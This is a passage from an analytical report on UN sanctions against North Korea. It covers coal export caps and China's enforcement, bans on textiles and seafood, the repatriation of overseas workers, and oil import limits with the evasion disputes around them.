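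Many of these companies depended on North Korean coal, and Berger doubted that Beijing would force them all to stop. National, provincial and local authorities often worked separately, and strict enforcement would hurt businesses owned by China's ethnic Korean minority, which could cause unrest. Berger expected China to publicize a few new rules while the world was watching, then return to its usual practice.

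The Council set an interim cap on North Korean coal exports of $53,495,894 or 1,000,866 tons for the rest of 2016. China suspended imports from 11 to 31 December, but its customs officers still released coal that sellers had already shipped, according to the Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations' *Report of China on the implementation of Security Council resolution 2321 (2016)* (2017). China imported about 2 million tons in December, worth $184 million, which was twice the tonnage limit and more than three times the value limit. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, China attributed the excess to the time it took to put the resolution into effect. That may explain part of the excess, since the Council had given importers no warning, but the cap was binding from the day of the vote.

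On 18 February 2017, China announced that it would suspend all imports of North Korean coal from the next day until the end of the year. The commerce minister said imports were already close to the UN limit, but this was not true of the 2017 limit. Chinese customs recorded imports of 2.67 million tons in January and February, which amounted to 36 percent of the tonnage limit and 55 percent of the value limit. The Congressional Research Service (2017), using the Committee's valuation, put the share of the value limit at 58 percent.

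China may have suspended imports to make up for what it had bought in December. The Congressional Research Service calculated that imports from December to February reached 91 percent of the value the Council had allowed for December and all of 2017. If so, the suspension would have cost North Korea little, because it had sold so much coal just before. However, the minister had referred only to imports in 2017.

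Sun, in 38 North, suggested other motives. About a week before the announcement, North Korea had tested a ballistic missile, and assassins had killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother Kim Jong Nam, who had been under Chinese protection. Either could have angered Beijing. China may also have wanted to show the new Trump administration that it was putting pressure on North Korea, to avoid demands to cut energy or food aid. Four days before the announcement, Von Hippel and Hayes had argued that China would use its coal purchases both to signal to Washington and to reward or punish North Korea. On this view, China had its own reasons to stop buying coal, and the cap gave it a convenient legal justification.

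Berger had therefore underestimated Beijing's willingness to stop its own companies, but was right that the outcome would depend on China. China went further than the resolution required, but a month later, in its report to the Committee, it opposed the "arbitrary interpretation or expansion" of the sanctions.

The suspension also left the warning system untested, and it might well have failed. If China had kept buying at the rate of the first seven weeks of 2017, it would have reached the value limit in late March. Its February figures, due on 30 March, would have shown a total of only about 70 percent of the limit, too low to trigger the first notice. That notice would have come with the March figures, after China had passed the limit.

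China's recorded coal purchases stopped after February. One unidentified country reported a very small purchase in March. NK News' *No member state purchases N. Korean coal for three months* found that no member state had reported any more purchases by the end of June.

### The full ban and the other minerals

By August 2017, when the Council banned all coal exports, the recorded trade had already been at or near zero for five months. UN News' *UN Security Council toughens sanctions on DPR Korea over ballistic missile launches* notes that resolution 2371 ended the limited exports for livelihood purposes. Without the resolution, a new yearly allowance of $401 million would have begun in January 2018. The ban was also much simpler to apply, because customs officers needed to know only the type of cargo and its origin and could do without a letter, a price or a running total. China enforced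 the ban from 15 August and again let through goods already on their way, according to SteelOrbis' *China bans imports of iron ore and coal from North Korea*.

The Council treated most other minerals more strictly from the start.

| Resolution | North Korean coal | Iron and iron ore | Other minerals newly banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 (March 2016) | Livelihood purposes only | Livelihood purposes only | Gold, titanium ore, vanadium ore, rare earths |
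| 2321 (November 2016) | Livelihood purposes only, up to the yearly cap | Livelihood purposes only, no cap | Copper, nickel, silver, zinc |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Banned | Banned | Lead and lead ore |

Coal and iron were the only minerals with a livelihood exemption. Iron kept its exemption for seventeen months, until August 2017, with no limit on quantity, so the iron rules still had the weakness that the Council had recognized in the coal rules.

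The other minerals had less in common. Gold can serve as money, and the Council worried that North Korea might use it to evade the financial sanctions. The resolution that banned gold exports therefore also extended the financial restrictions to couriers carrying gold into or out of the country. Titanium and vanadium are used in steel alloys, as China Daily pointed out. The paragraph of resolution 2321 that bans copper, nickel, silver and zinc gives no reason, but the revenue argument applies to any metal with a foreign buyer.

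A ban that lists specific goods can leave out related ones. Von Hippel and Hayes were surprised that resolution 2321 listed iron and iron ore but not steel. Official statistics still openly record some trade in goods related to the banned minerals. In September 2026 North Korea doubled its exports to China of an alloy and of carbon additives for steelmaking, according to Chinese customs data cited in *North Korea boosts exports linked to steelmaking, fuel imports from China* (Sokolin, 2026).

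### Russian coal through Rajin

From resolution 2270 onward, the Council exempted from its restrictions coal from other countries that passed through North Korea only for export from Rajin, a port near the Chinese and Russian borders. The buying state had to confirm the coal's foreign origin "on the basis of credible information" and notify the 1718 Committee in advance. The sale also had to be unrelated to raising money for the weapons programs.

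In practice this meant Russian coal on its way to China. In 2014 the railway between Russia and the port of Rajin was newly renovated, and the port had modern coal facilities. Russian coal shipments on this route rose from about 100,000 tons that year to about 1.4 million tons in 2016, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration.

The exception was reasonable in principle, because the Council was not trying to restrict Russian coal. It also required importers to distinguish between Russian and North Korean coal that left from the same port. The Energy Information Administration said it could not determine whether all the coal sold under the exception came from outside North Korea. A trader with a false certificate of origin could present North Korean coal as legal cargo.

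### Evasion and present exports

North Korea looked for other buyers as soon as China stopped buying. In its midterm report, completed in August 2017, the UN Panel of Experts (2017) found that North Korea was sending coal to Malaysia and Viet Nam, and also shipping it through third countries. The Panel also found that the country had used indirect routes to export almost all the goods the Council had banned, earning at least $270 million in about six months. The Panel's next report, published in 2018, put the figure at nearly $200 million for January to September 2017. Both figures include goods other than coal, and they are only rough guides, since the second is smaller but covers a longer period.

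The Panel also described how coal traders forged documents, moved cargo between ships and ports to hide its origin, sent vessels on misleading routes and manipulated the signals that show a ship's position. In a later report (United Nations, 2019), the Panel noted an increasing number of ship-to-ship coal transfers. These methods are expensive because a trader has to pay for extra ships and false papers and risks losing the cargo, and the buyer can demand a discount.

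South Korea's National Intelligence Service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025. Opposition lawmaker Yu Yong-weon released the figure, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). Yu says North Korea uses both its own and foreign ships, and has recently tried to sell more coal to China and other countries by labeling it as Russian. The estimate is about 8 percent of what China alone bought in 2015, and a fifth of the 7.5 million tons that the cap would have allowed in a year of low prices.

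Two research groups, the Seoul-based Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights (NKHR) and the British organization Data Desk, think the real amount is larger. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) summarizes their joint report of June 2026. The groups counted large ships in satellite images of five major North Korean ports and found 783 in 2019 and 3,756 in 2025. At Nampo, the main coal port, the number rose from 554 to more than 3,000. They also used ship-tracking data to count visits by sanctioned vessels to foreign ports, which rose from four in 2019 to as many as 25 in 2025. According to the report, the trade sped up after Russia's veto in March 2024 ended the UN Panel.

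NKHR called the intelligence estimate a "bare minimum". A bulk carrier holds about 39,000 tons, so 1.5 million tons would fill fewer than 40 ships in a year, which seems low for a port as busy as Nampo. But the satellite count includes ships that carried other goods or none, and it depends on how often satellites photograph a port and how long ships wait there. North Korea supplied large quantities of artillery shells to Russia during part of this period, so some of the additional shipping may have been unrelated to coal. The count is good evidence that the ports have become much busier, but not of how much coal went through them. Even if North Korea exported three times the intelligence estimate, the total would be less than a quarter of the 2015 level.

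The report also bears on the old livelihood exemption. It found that companies with ties to the Ministry of National Defence run almost all of the coal trade and that the earnings go to the military and the security agencies. Political prisoners, unpaid soldiers and descendants of South Korean prisoners of war work in the mines. The researchers interviewed 22 people, including former prisoners and former officials, which is a small sample for a whole industry. If the account is broadly right, coal exports now do even less for ordinary people's livelihoods than the estimate of $1 a ton in wages suggests.

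Some governments still act against illegal shipments. According to an American government memorandum from early December 2026, Cambodia has seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, though not necessarily coal (Kim, 2026, *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says*). China remains important to the future of North Korea's coal industry. In late October 2026, more than 20 North Korean coal officials and scientists visited a company in China that develops automated mining technology. Hou (2026), in *North Korean coal officials tour Chinese mining firm amid modernization drive*, interprets the visit as a sign that North Korea wants Chinese help to modernize its mines. Under resolution 2321, China may cooperate with North Korean officials in most technical fields only if it determines that the work will not help the weapons programs and notifies the 1718 Committee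 in advance.

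## Textiles, seafood and overseas workers

After China stopped buying North Korean coal in February 2017, clothing became North Korea's main export. Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that China bought $147.5 million worth of North Korean clothing in the second quarter of that year, or 38 percent of its imports from the country. China also bought $68 million worth of seafood that quarter. Both trades were still legal. Between August and December 2017, the Security Council banned them, along with trade in many other goods that North Koreans grew or made, and then ordered states to send home North Koreans working abroad.

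These measures affected ordinary workers more directly than the mineral bans. Steptoe noted in 2017 that textiles were a more important source of jobs for North Koreans than the commodities in the earlier resolutions.

### How the clothing trade worked

North Korean factories mostly sewed clothes to order for Chinese companies. Lee and Gray describe the usual arrangement in *North Korea, Apparel Production Networks and UN Sanctions*. A Chinese company sent cloth, equipment and money to a North Korean factory, which provided the workers and the building, and the finished clothes went back to China. The Chinese company paid a fee for each item, for example $1.50, and deducted the cost of other supplies. Firms in Chinese border cities such as Dandong then checked, ironed and packed the clothes for sale in China or abroad.

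The arrangement suited both sides. North Korean trading companies earned foreign currency without having to buy cloth or find customers overseas. Chinese manufacturers faced rising wages and a shortage of workers in northeastern China. A trader interviewed for *North Korea factories humming with 'Made in China' clothes, traders say* (Wong and Wen, 2017) said manufacturers could save up to 75 percent by having clothes made in North Korea. North Korea's clothing exports to China under these contracts grew from about $67 million in 2007 to $799 million in 2015.

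A Dutch consultant told NWA Online that the savings were greatest for clothes that need a lot of handwork, such as bras and winter sportswear. Almost all the clothes carried a "Made in China" label, and the final buyer often did not know where they came from. In 2016 the Australian brand Rip Curl apologized after some of its ski clothing turned out to have been made in North Korea.

Because the cloth came from China, the value of the exports overstates what North Korea earned. Panjiva's *UN Snips North Korea's Role as China's Seamstress* compares the $724 million of clothing that China bought from North Korea in 2016 with the $374 million of fabric and fiber it sold there. The difference, $350 million, is less than half of the "almost $800 million" that Nikki Haley said the textile ban would cost North Korea, a figure that did not subtract the cost of materials. Some of the fabric probably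 became clothes for North Koreans, so the real loss may have been higher than $350 million.

The economist Marcus Noland told NWA Online that clothing was the only export outside natural resources that was really growing. Lee and Gray argue that the sanctions cut short the kind of development that had taken other Asian countries out of poverty, which started with simple manufacturing for foreign companies. Under the revenue argument, however, a growing export industry was an obvious target.

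### The export bans

The Council banned seafood exports in resolution 2371 and textile exports in resolution 2375. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *United Nations Security Council Sanctions Against the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017) reproduces both texts. The seafood ban covers fish, crustaceans and mollusks "in all forms". The textile ban covers fabric and clothes, whether finished or partly finished, so a Chinese company could not get around it by importing partly finished clothes and completing them itself.

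The Council also restricted joint ventures, which are businesses run together by foreign and North Korean partners. In August 2017 it banned new ones and further investment in existing ones. Five weeks later it ordered states to close all of them within 120 days, by 9 January 2018, unless the 1718 Committee approved them. It indicated that non-profit public utility projects were most likely to be approved. It also permanently exempted existing hydroelectric projects between China and North Korea and the Russian port and rail project at Rajin. These exemptions protected the interests of China and Russia, permanent members of the Council that border North Korea.

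In resolution 2397 the Council defined the new export bans by HS code, the international customs number for a class of goods. Customs offices around the world use the same codes, so officials have less room to disagree about what a ban covers. But the classes are broad. Code 84, for example, covers machinery of almost every kind, and code 08 covers fruit and nuts.

The Council usually gave traders time to complete existing contracts.

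| Resolution | Banned exports | Time to complete existing contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 2371 | Coal | None |
| 2371 | Seafood, iron, iron ore, lead, lead ore | 30 days |
| 2375 | Textiles | 90 days |
| 2397 | Farm products (HS codes 07, 08 and 12), earth and stone (25), wood (44), machinery (84), electrical equipment (85), ships (89) | 30 days |

To use the extra time, a buyer needed a written contract made before the vote, and the buyer's government had to report the imports to the Committee. The Council did not explain why textiles got 90 days. One likely reason is that Chinese companies had already sent cloth to North Korean factories and would have lost it under an immediate ban.

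North Korea's textile exports to China rose throughout 2017, from $32 million in January to $63 million in September, according to NK News' *North Korean textile imports continue to rise ahead of UN ban*. At September's rate, the 90 days would bring in almost $190 million before subtracting the cost of cloth. China then enforced the deadline, at least officially. NK News' *Chinese imports of North Korean textiles fall sharply in December* dates the end of the period to 11 December 2017, and from January 2018 Chinese customs recorded no clothing imports from North Korea.

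### Smuggling and substitutes

The official figure of zero was probably too low. Lee and Gray point out that North Korea kept importing materials for making clothes, which was still legal. In 2019 it bought about $189 million of synthetic filament textiles from China, slightly more than in 2016, and about $90 million of knitted fabric, up from $85 million. North Koreans reportedly had less money to spend on clothes than before the sanctions, so Lee and Gray conclude that factories were still sewing for Chinese customers and smuggling the clothes across the border. This evidence is indirect, since some of the cloth could have been stored or made into clothes for the home market.

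Individual cases support their view. Smugglers took sacks of clothes across the Yalu River to Dandong on small fishing boats. In August 2018 a factory in Pyongyang delivered about 20,000 jackets to Dandong, which a South Korean home shopping company then sold as Chinese-made. Lee and Gray doubt that smuggling made up for the loss of legal trade. The smuggling largely stopped in early 2020, when North Korea closed its border because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

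North Korea also made up for lost seafood sales by selling Chinese boats the right to fish in its waters. The Council clarified in resolution 2397 that the seafood ban covered fishing rights too, but the sales continued. Haggard and Zhang cite an estimate by South Korean researchers that North Korea earned about $532 million from fishing rights between 2017 and 2021, including $246 million in 2019. If the second quarter of 2017 was typical, China had been buying about $270 million worth of seafood a year, so the fishing rights may have replaced most of that income in 2019. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers inferred the payments from the number of boats that satellites detected in North Korean waters.

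Other exports grew because the Council had not banned them. In 2019 North Korea sold China $50 million worth of watches, 58 percent more than the year before, and $29 million worth of wigs. It also sold shoes and footballs. These goods accounted for about half of its official exports to China, but watches and wigs together earned about a tenth of what clothing had in 2015. The profit was smaller still, because North Korea imported $70 million of watch parts from China in 2019, more than the value of the watches it exported.

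Wigs have since become the country's most visible legal export. By 2023 the customs class that includes wigs, false hair, feathers and artificial flowers made up 57.3 percent of North Korea's reported exports, according to Haggard and Zhang. The trade works much as the clothing trade did. North Korea imports raw human hair from China and sends back finished hairpieces.

In a draft resolution that leaked in December 2019, China and Russia proposed lifting the bans on seafood, textiles and workers abroad. Haggard and Zhang estimate that seafood and textiles had consistently made up 30 to 40 percent of North Korea's exports. The Council did not adopt the draft.

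### Workers abroad before the ban

Before 2017, North Koreans reportedly worked in 45 countries, in places such as building sites in Russia and the Gulf and clothing factories in China. Lee and Gray cite an estimate of around 80,000 in China alone, including about 30,000 in the Dandong area in 2016. Local governments in northeast China encouraged the hiring because local factories were short of workers. Youngor, one of China's largest makers of men's clothing, hired more than 1,500 North Koreans in a year at its new plant in the border city of Hunchun. By July 2016 they made up over 70 percent of the plant's workforce.

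Estimates of what these workers earned vary widely. In 2015 Marzuki Darusman, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights in North Korea, put the worldwide total at more than 50,000 workers and $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion a year. For 50,000 workers, that is $24,000 to $46,000 each, which is hard to reconcile with the wages journalists found. A factory owner in Dandong told Wong and Wen in 2017 that his North Korean workers earned about $300 a month, half the average for Chinese workers, and that they kept around a third of it. At that rate, 80,000 workers would have earned about $290 million a year, and the North Korean government would have taken about $190 million of it. Other workers may have earned more than those in one sewing factory, but probably not enough to reach Darusman's range.

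The estimates disagree for several reasons. China publishes no figures on North Korean workers, and many of them live in closed dormitories where outsiders cannot count them. Their number also changes from year to year. A Chinese specialist told Wong and Wen that it had already fallen from a peak two or three years earlier. Some estimates may also count all wages, and others only the government's share.

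### From a freeze on permits to an order to return

The Council's first step was a targeted one. In resolution 2371 it put the Mansudae Overseas Project Group on the sanctions list for sending workers abroad to build statues and monuments, reportedly in 15 countries, most of them in Africa. In the same resolution it also began to restrict all North Korean workers abroad, whoever employed them. It tightened these rules twice before the end of the year:

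- **August 2017 (resolution 2371).** Each state had to keep the number of work permits for North Koreans at or below its level on the day of the vote. Employers could still replace workers who went home.
- **September 2017 (resolution 2375).** States could not issue new work permits except under contracts from before the vote. The number of workers would therefore fall as their contracts ended.
- **December 2017 (resolution 2397).** States had to send home all North Koreans earning income in their territory, along with the officials who supervised them, within 24 months, by 22 December 2019.

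The Committee could approve exceptions to the first two rules, such as for humanitarian work. In resolution 2397 the Council exempted North Koreans who were also citizens of the host state and those who could not be sent back under refugee or human rights law.

The earlier rules applied to work permits, so an employer could try to avoid them by bringing in workers on another kind of visa. In resolution 2397, adopted in December, the Council referred instead to North Koreans "earning income", whatever papers they hold. This includes someone who enters Russia as a student and then works in a factory.

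States had to report by March 2019 how many workers they had sent home in the first year and, if it was fewer than half, explain why. Final reports were due a year later. Russia reported that the number of North Koreans with valid work permits had fallen from about 30,000 to about 11,500 during 2018, but this count does not include anyone working on another kind of visa. China said that it had sent home more than half of its workers but did not give a number.

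Some workers stayed on or returned. Lee and Gray found that North Koreans continued to work in Chinese factories on short-term visitor visas or permits, often with help from Chinese companies and local governments. The Youngor plant in Hunchun had around 3,000 North Korean workers in the first half of 2018. States could no longer issue most new permits by then, but the deadline for sending workers home was still more than a year away.

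A month after the deadline, North Korea closed its border to everyone, including its own citizens. It did not start readmitting those stuck abroad until August 2023. For more than three years, therefore, host states had a practical reason not to send workers home, whether or not they had intended to.

### Workers abroad in 2025

The most detailed recent estimates come from the MSMT, the eleven-state monitoring group. Its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published on 16 September, estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, in at least 17 countries, and that they earned $450 million to $800 million for the government in 2025.

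Nearly all of North Korea's overseas workers are in China and Russia. The MSMT estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 work in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia. Subtracting these from the totals leaves only about 600 to 1,300 workers in all the other host countries combined. They work in Southeast Asia, Central Asia and Africa, according to *N. Korea's overseas workers generate up to $800m a year* (Jung, 2026). If these figures are roughly right, most of the 45 earlier host countries have sent their workers home or let very few stay. The ban failed mainly in China and Russia, which had bargained to weaken it in 2017.

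The number of North Korean workers in China is growing again. Between 10,000 and 20,000 went home from 2023 to 2025, after the border reopened. But about 10,000 new workers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, and the MSMT expects more.

The MSMT says the Russian government created a student visa scheme to disguise North Korean workers as students. Some of them make military drones in Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. The headline figure in Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026) comes from the same report, but it is close to the MSMT's upper estimate for all North Korean workers in Russia, so it is best read as a maximum. The following month, the rights group GRC described a similar scheme, in which a Russian broker network backed by North Korea brought in workers on student visas and placed them at sites including a military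 rations factory, according to The Straits Times' *Moscow, Pyongyang back network sending workers to Russian factories, report says* (2026).

The MSMT estimates that the North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of overseas workers' wages, and sometimes more than they earn, which leaves them in debt to it. The revenue argument is stronger for these workers than for most civilian trade because so much of the money goes straight to the government.

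The MSMT's earnings estimate is harder to explain than its estimate of the number of workers. A worker in Russia earns an average of about $7,500 a year, and monthly wages there can be up to five times those in China. Most of the workers are in China, yet the MSMT's total earnings divided by its total number of workers come to about $7,900 each at the high end and $12,600 at the low end. IT workers may account for some of the difference, since the MSMT says they can earn up to $10,000 a month. Haggard and Zhang cite a 2024 UN Panel estimate that IT workers alone could bring in $250 million to $600 million a year. If that estimate is right, a small group of programmers may earn about as much for the government as tens of thousands of people in factories and on building sites.

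The MSMT relies on information from its member governments and on public sources. It acknowledges that it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it cites, but has "high confidence" in its findings. Before publication it contacted 35 countries and included their replies where they gave substantial new information. Its members all want stricter enforcement, which is a reason for some caution. Estimates of the number of workers range from 35,600 to almost three times as many, which shows how little outsiders can observe.

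Five days later, North Korea's Foreign Ministry rejected the report, saying the MSMT had fabricated it to make normal, mutually beneficial economic cooperation look illegal (Reuters, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*, 2026). The statement also called the MSMT a "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*, 2026). North Korea is right that the MSMT has no UN mandate, but the ban on employing North Korean workers comes from the Security Council.

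## Limits on imports of oil and machinery

The Security Council restricted North Korea's imports less than its exports, but most of the economy needs the goods it did limit (oil, machinery, vehicles and metals). Import limits cut off goods directly, whereas export bans cut income and leave the government to choose what to stop buying. Trucks, tractors and irrigation pumps stop without diesel, as do the generators that hospitals use when the power fails.

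The revenue argument hardly applies to imports. The case for limiting them was that the army and the weapons factories also need fuel and machines, and that shortages might push the government to negotiate. After the vote on resolution 2375, Nikki Haley said the Council had hit North Korea's ability to "fuel and fund" its nuclear program, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. This case is weaker because the North Korean government decides who gets the remaining fuel.

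### The aviation fuel ban of 2016

The Council first restricted fuel in resolution 2270, which banned sales of aviation fuel to North Korea, including jet fuel and kerosene-type rocket fuel. The 1718 Committee could approve deliveries for "verified essential humanitarian needs", and passenger planes abroad could still take on enough fuel to fly to North Korea and back.

*Sanctioning Kerosene and Jet Fuel in North Korea* (Hayes, von Hippel and Cavazos, 2016) argued that restricting jet fuel imports would mainly affect households, although the measure looked targeted because the air force and the rocket program use such fuel. Jet fuel is a form of kerosene, which many North Koreans burn in lamps because the power supply is unreliable. The paper estimated that in 2010 the armed forces used 32,200 tons of jet fuel and kerosene, civilian transport 16,000 tons and urban households 18,000 tons.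 North Korea's own refineries made about 28,200 tons from imported crude oil. If kerosene imports stopped, the armed forces could take all of the domestic output and be only slightly short.

They expected no effect on rocket launches, because these use little fuel and North Korea can probably make it itself. They also expected little effect on the air force in a war, because its planes would be destroyed or in shelters within a day and it probably had enough fuel stored to last that long. But the Council had named only jet and rocket grades of kerosene, and it later listed kerosene among the refined products that states could sell within a yearly limit. Households would therefore lose their lamp fuel only if sellers treated ordinary kerosene and the banned grades as the same product.

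### The oil limits of September 2017

The first American draft of resolution 2375 proposed a total ban on supplying North Korea with crude oil, refined products, condensates (light oils that separate from natural gas) and natural gas liquids. China had resisted an oil embargo before, as Security Council Report noted. The final text kept the total ban only for condensates and natural gas liquids. Haley said this would stop North Korea from substituting them for other fuels. But according to *Impact of UNSC Resolution 2375 on DPRK Oil Imports* (von Hippel and Hayes, 2017), North Korea used little of either and largely lacked the equipment to use more.

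For crude oil, the Council limited each supplier separately. In any 12 months, a state could supply no more than it had in the 12 months before the resolution, according to the text reproduced by the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore. This allowed the pipeline from the Chinese city of Dandong to the refinery at Sinuiju, just across the border, to keep operating, while preventing other countries from selling more. China exported 470,000 to 580,000 tons of crude a year to North Korea from 2001 to 2013, and von Hippel and Hayes estimated that it had continued to supply about 500,000 tons, or 3.7 million barrels, a year.

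The Council limited imports of refined products such as gasoline and diesel to 500,000 barrels for the last three months of 2017 and 2 million barrels a year from January 2018. Sellers had to report their deliveries every 30 days and could not deal with anyone linked to the weapons programs. The fuel had to be exclusively for the livelihood of North Koreans. As with coal, warning notices were due at 75, 90 and 95 percent of the limit, and sales had to stop at 95 percent.

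The limit cut North Korea's fuel imports by either a tenth or more than half, depending on how much it had been importing. Chinese customs recorded nearly 2.2 million barrels of petroleum products a year, but some American officials believed the true figure was about 4.5 million, according to BOE Report (2017). Von Hippel and Hayes favored the higher figure because they believed many deliveries did not appear in customs records. They based their own upper estimate of 5.17 million barrels on what North Korea's vehicles and machines would need, not on a count of shipments.

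### The lower limits of December 2017

The limit of 2 million barrels never took effect. Ten days before it was due to start, the Council replaced it in resolution 2397 with a limit of 500,000 barrels. The Council also replaced the separate crude limits for each supplier with one yearly limit for all suppliers combined. The table compares both resolutions with American estimates of earlier imports.

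| Barrels a year | Before the limits | Resolution 2375 | Resolution 2397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined products | 4.5 million | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Crude oil | 4 million | Each supplier's previous level | 4 million (or 525,000 tons) |
| Total | 8.5 million | About 6 million | 4.5 million |

The U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017) describes an 89 percent cut in refined products. This is correct by the American figures, but it makes the measure look stricter than it was, because North Korea also makes gasoline and diesel from imported crude. By the same figures, its total oil supply would fall by 47 percent. The crude limit was slightly above what von Hippel and Hayes thought China was already supplying, so it probably did not reduce crude imports.

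The Council also supervised crude less closely than refined products. States supplying crude had to report every 90 days, but the Council did not require warning notices as deliveries neared the limit. In the same resolution, it promised to restrict oil further after another major test. In 2022, however, China and Russia vetoed a draft that would have lowered the refined limit to 375,000 barrels, among other measures, as NK News reported.

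### Rationing and substitution

A week before resolution 2375, Hayes and von Hippel (2017), in *Sanctions on North Korean Oil Imports*, examined how North Korea would cope if China and Russia cut its oil supply. Writing for the Nautilus Institute, an American research group, they estimated that the armed forces used about a third of the country's oil and had stored enough for at least a year of routine use. They therefore looked to the civilian economy and identified seven ways it could save oil.

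| Use of oil | Possible saving |
|---|---|
| Diesel generators at businesses and other sites | Cut off half of users |
| Private gasoline generators | Cut off most users |
| Heavy fuel oil in power stations | Halve its use |
| Heavy fuel oil in minerals, cement and other industries | Switch to coal or close plants |
| Diesel trucks, trains and boats | Run some older trucks on gas from wood or coal, and reduce other traffic |
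| Gasoline cars and trucks | Halve their fuel |
| Kerosene lamps and gas stoves | Replace half the fuel with electricity, wood or coal |

Together these measures could save nearly 40 percent of the oil the country used, the equivalent of 3.7 million barrels of crude a year. By American figures, that was more than the 2.5 million barrels North Korea lost under resolution 2375, but slightly less than the 4 million it would lose under resolution 2397. The comparison is rough because barrels of crude and gasoline contain different amounts of energy. Hayes and von Hippel also called their estimates "very rough and preliminary", because they had extended figures for 2010 by assuming steady growth.

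The analysts expected ordinary people to bear most of the hardship. People would walk, or push buses instead of riding in them, and homes would have less light. None of the seven savings came from farming or fishing, but the analysts still expected farmers to have less diesel for pumping water to rice fields and taking food to market before it spoiled. People would also cut down more trees for fuel, causing erosion and floods that would damage later harvests. Private fuel markets would help the country adjust, but the fuel would go to whoever could pay the most.

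Hayes and von Hippel thought North Koreans would endure all this without serious unrest. They also objected to the timing, because China would lose its remaining influence in Pyongyang if it cut oil supplies before the United States was ready to negotiate, and North Korea would have time to invest in substitutes that would make later cuts less effective. Haley thought "half measures" had already failed. They disagreed mainly about whether North Korea would respond to pressure before talks began, which cannot be determined from an estimate of fuel use.

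### Machinery, vehicles and metals

In resolution 2397 the Council also banned sales to North Korea of industrial machinery and electrical equipment (HS codes 84 and 85), vehicles and ships (86 to 89), and iron, steel and other metals (72 to 83). The U.S. Mission to the United Nations estimated that these goods made up about 30 percent of North Korea's imports in 2016 and were worth nearly $1.2 billion.

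The ban had a military purpose and an economic one. A machine tool can make missile parts, and a heavy truck can carry a missile. But resolution 2270 had already required states to refuse any item they judged could contribute to the weapons programs, so the new ban mattered most for goods that nobody had linked to weapons. Customs officers no longer had to guess what a buyer would do with a lathe. The ban also put pressure on industry as a whole, which the American mission presented as a way to reach the government and the elite.

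The same codes include water pumps, farm machinery, tractors, bicycles and hand tools. The Council included no livelihood exemption for these goods and gave traders no time to complete existing contracts, although it gave buyers of North Korean machinery 30 days. The paragraph's only exception was for spare parts needed to keep listed models of civilian passenger planes safe. Any other sale needed approval from the Committee, which could grant it case by case for aid work or another purpose consistent with the resolutions.

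The ban also made it harder to save oil. Hayes and von Hippel had expected some households to replace kerosene lamps with solar power, but the ban covered solar panels, which come under code 85. North Korea would need foreign parts, or its own copies of them, to keep its old trucks and generators running.

### Transfers between ships

Most crude oil came through a pipeline that China controlled. Refined products also came by sea, where North Korea could more easily hide the shipments. In resolution 2375, the Council banned ship-to-ship transfers of cargo at sea with North Korean vessels. A tanker can load fuel legally in a foreign port and transfer it to a North Korean ship without either appearing to trade with the other's country.

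North Korea had 24 tankers capable of ship-to-ship oil transfers, according to a shipping advisory from OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers American sanctions. Crews painted over ships' names and identification numbers and turned off the equipment that broadcast their position. In its March 2018 report, the Panel of Experts described a multi-million-dollar business of brokers and ship charterers that also involved "unwitting" oil suppliers (United Nations). A year later, the Panel found that the transfers were growing and that global banks and insurers were unknowingly handling payments and covering the ships. One government told the Panel that North Korea had already obtained more than 500,000 barrels in 2018 (United Nations).

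In July 2018 the United States asked the 1718 Committee to declare that North Korea had exceeded the limit and to stop all further deliveries. Russia and China asked for more time, according to VOA News' *Russia, China Delay US Push for Halt of Refined Petroleum* (2018). The United States tried again in 2019 with 25 other countries, but Russia and China blocked the request, according to The Diplomat's *Russia China block UN from saying North Korea violated sanctions* (2019). The Committee decides by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can block a decision.

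In July 2020, 43 states reported 56 illegal shipments in the first five months of that year. They estimated that these shipments and the deliveries declared by China and Russia totaled between 600,000 and 1.6 million barrels. The range is wide, probably because outsiders did not know how full the tankers were. Russia and China replied that there was too little photographic evidence. The objection had some basis, since satellite images had been supplied for only 20 of the shipments, but even the states' lowest estimate was above the yearly limit.

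### Tons and barrels

Russia and China also objected that the Council had set the limit in barrels, which measure volume, while they reported their deliveries in tons. The number of barrels in a ton depends on the product, because gasoline is lighter than heavy fuel oil. Von Hippel and Hayes had warned the day after the vote on resolution 2375 that there was "no such thing as a 'barrel of refined product'", and that this could make the limit hard to enforce. In resolution 2397 the Council set the limit for crude oil in both units, but the limit for refined products only in barrels.

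*Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council* (Talmon and Dickmann-Peña, 2020) gives the amounts that Russia and China reported. The highest total for a full year was 56,207 tons, in 2019. The table converts this total at different rates.

| Barrels per ton | Basis for the rate | 2019 deliveries in barrels | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | Residual fuel oil | 360,000 | 71.9% |
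| 7.62 | Council's rate for crude | 428,000 | 85.6% |
| 8.0 | Industry average for mixed products | 450,000 | 89.9% |
| 8.4 | Gasoline | 472,000 | 94.4% |

The secretary would therefore have sent no notice, one or two, depending on the rate used. The declared deliveries alone would not have reached 95 percent, the level at which sales had to stop, at any of these rates. But they would have left little room below that limit for smuggled fuel. At the industry average, another 25,000 barrels would have been enough to reach it.

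Talmon and Dickmann-Peña conclude that Russia and China used the dispute to prevent that notice. Companies in both countries already used standard conversion rates, and neither government proposed a rate of its own. A Chinese spokesperson said that the resolution did not specify a unit and that the question was technically complicated. The Council had indeed told states to report "the amount" without naming a unit, but a government that wanted to observe a limit in barrels could easily have converted its figures.

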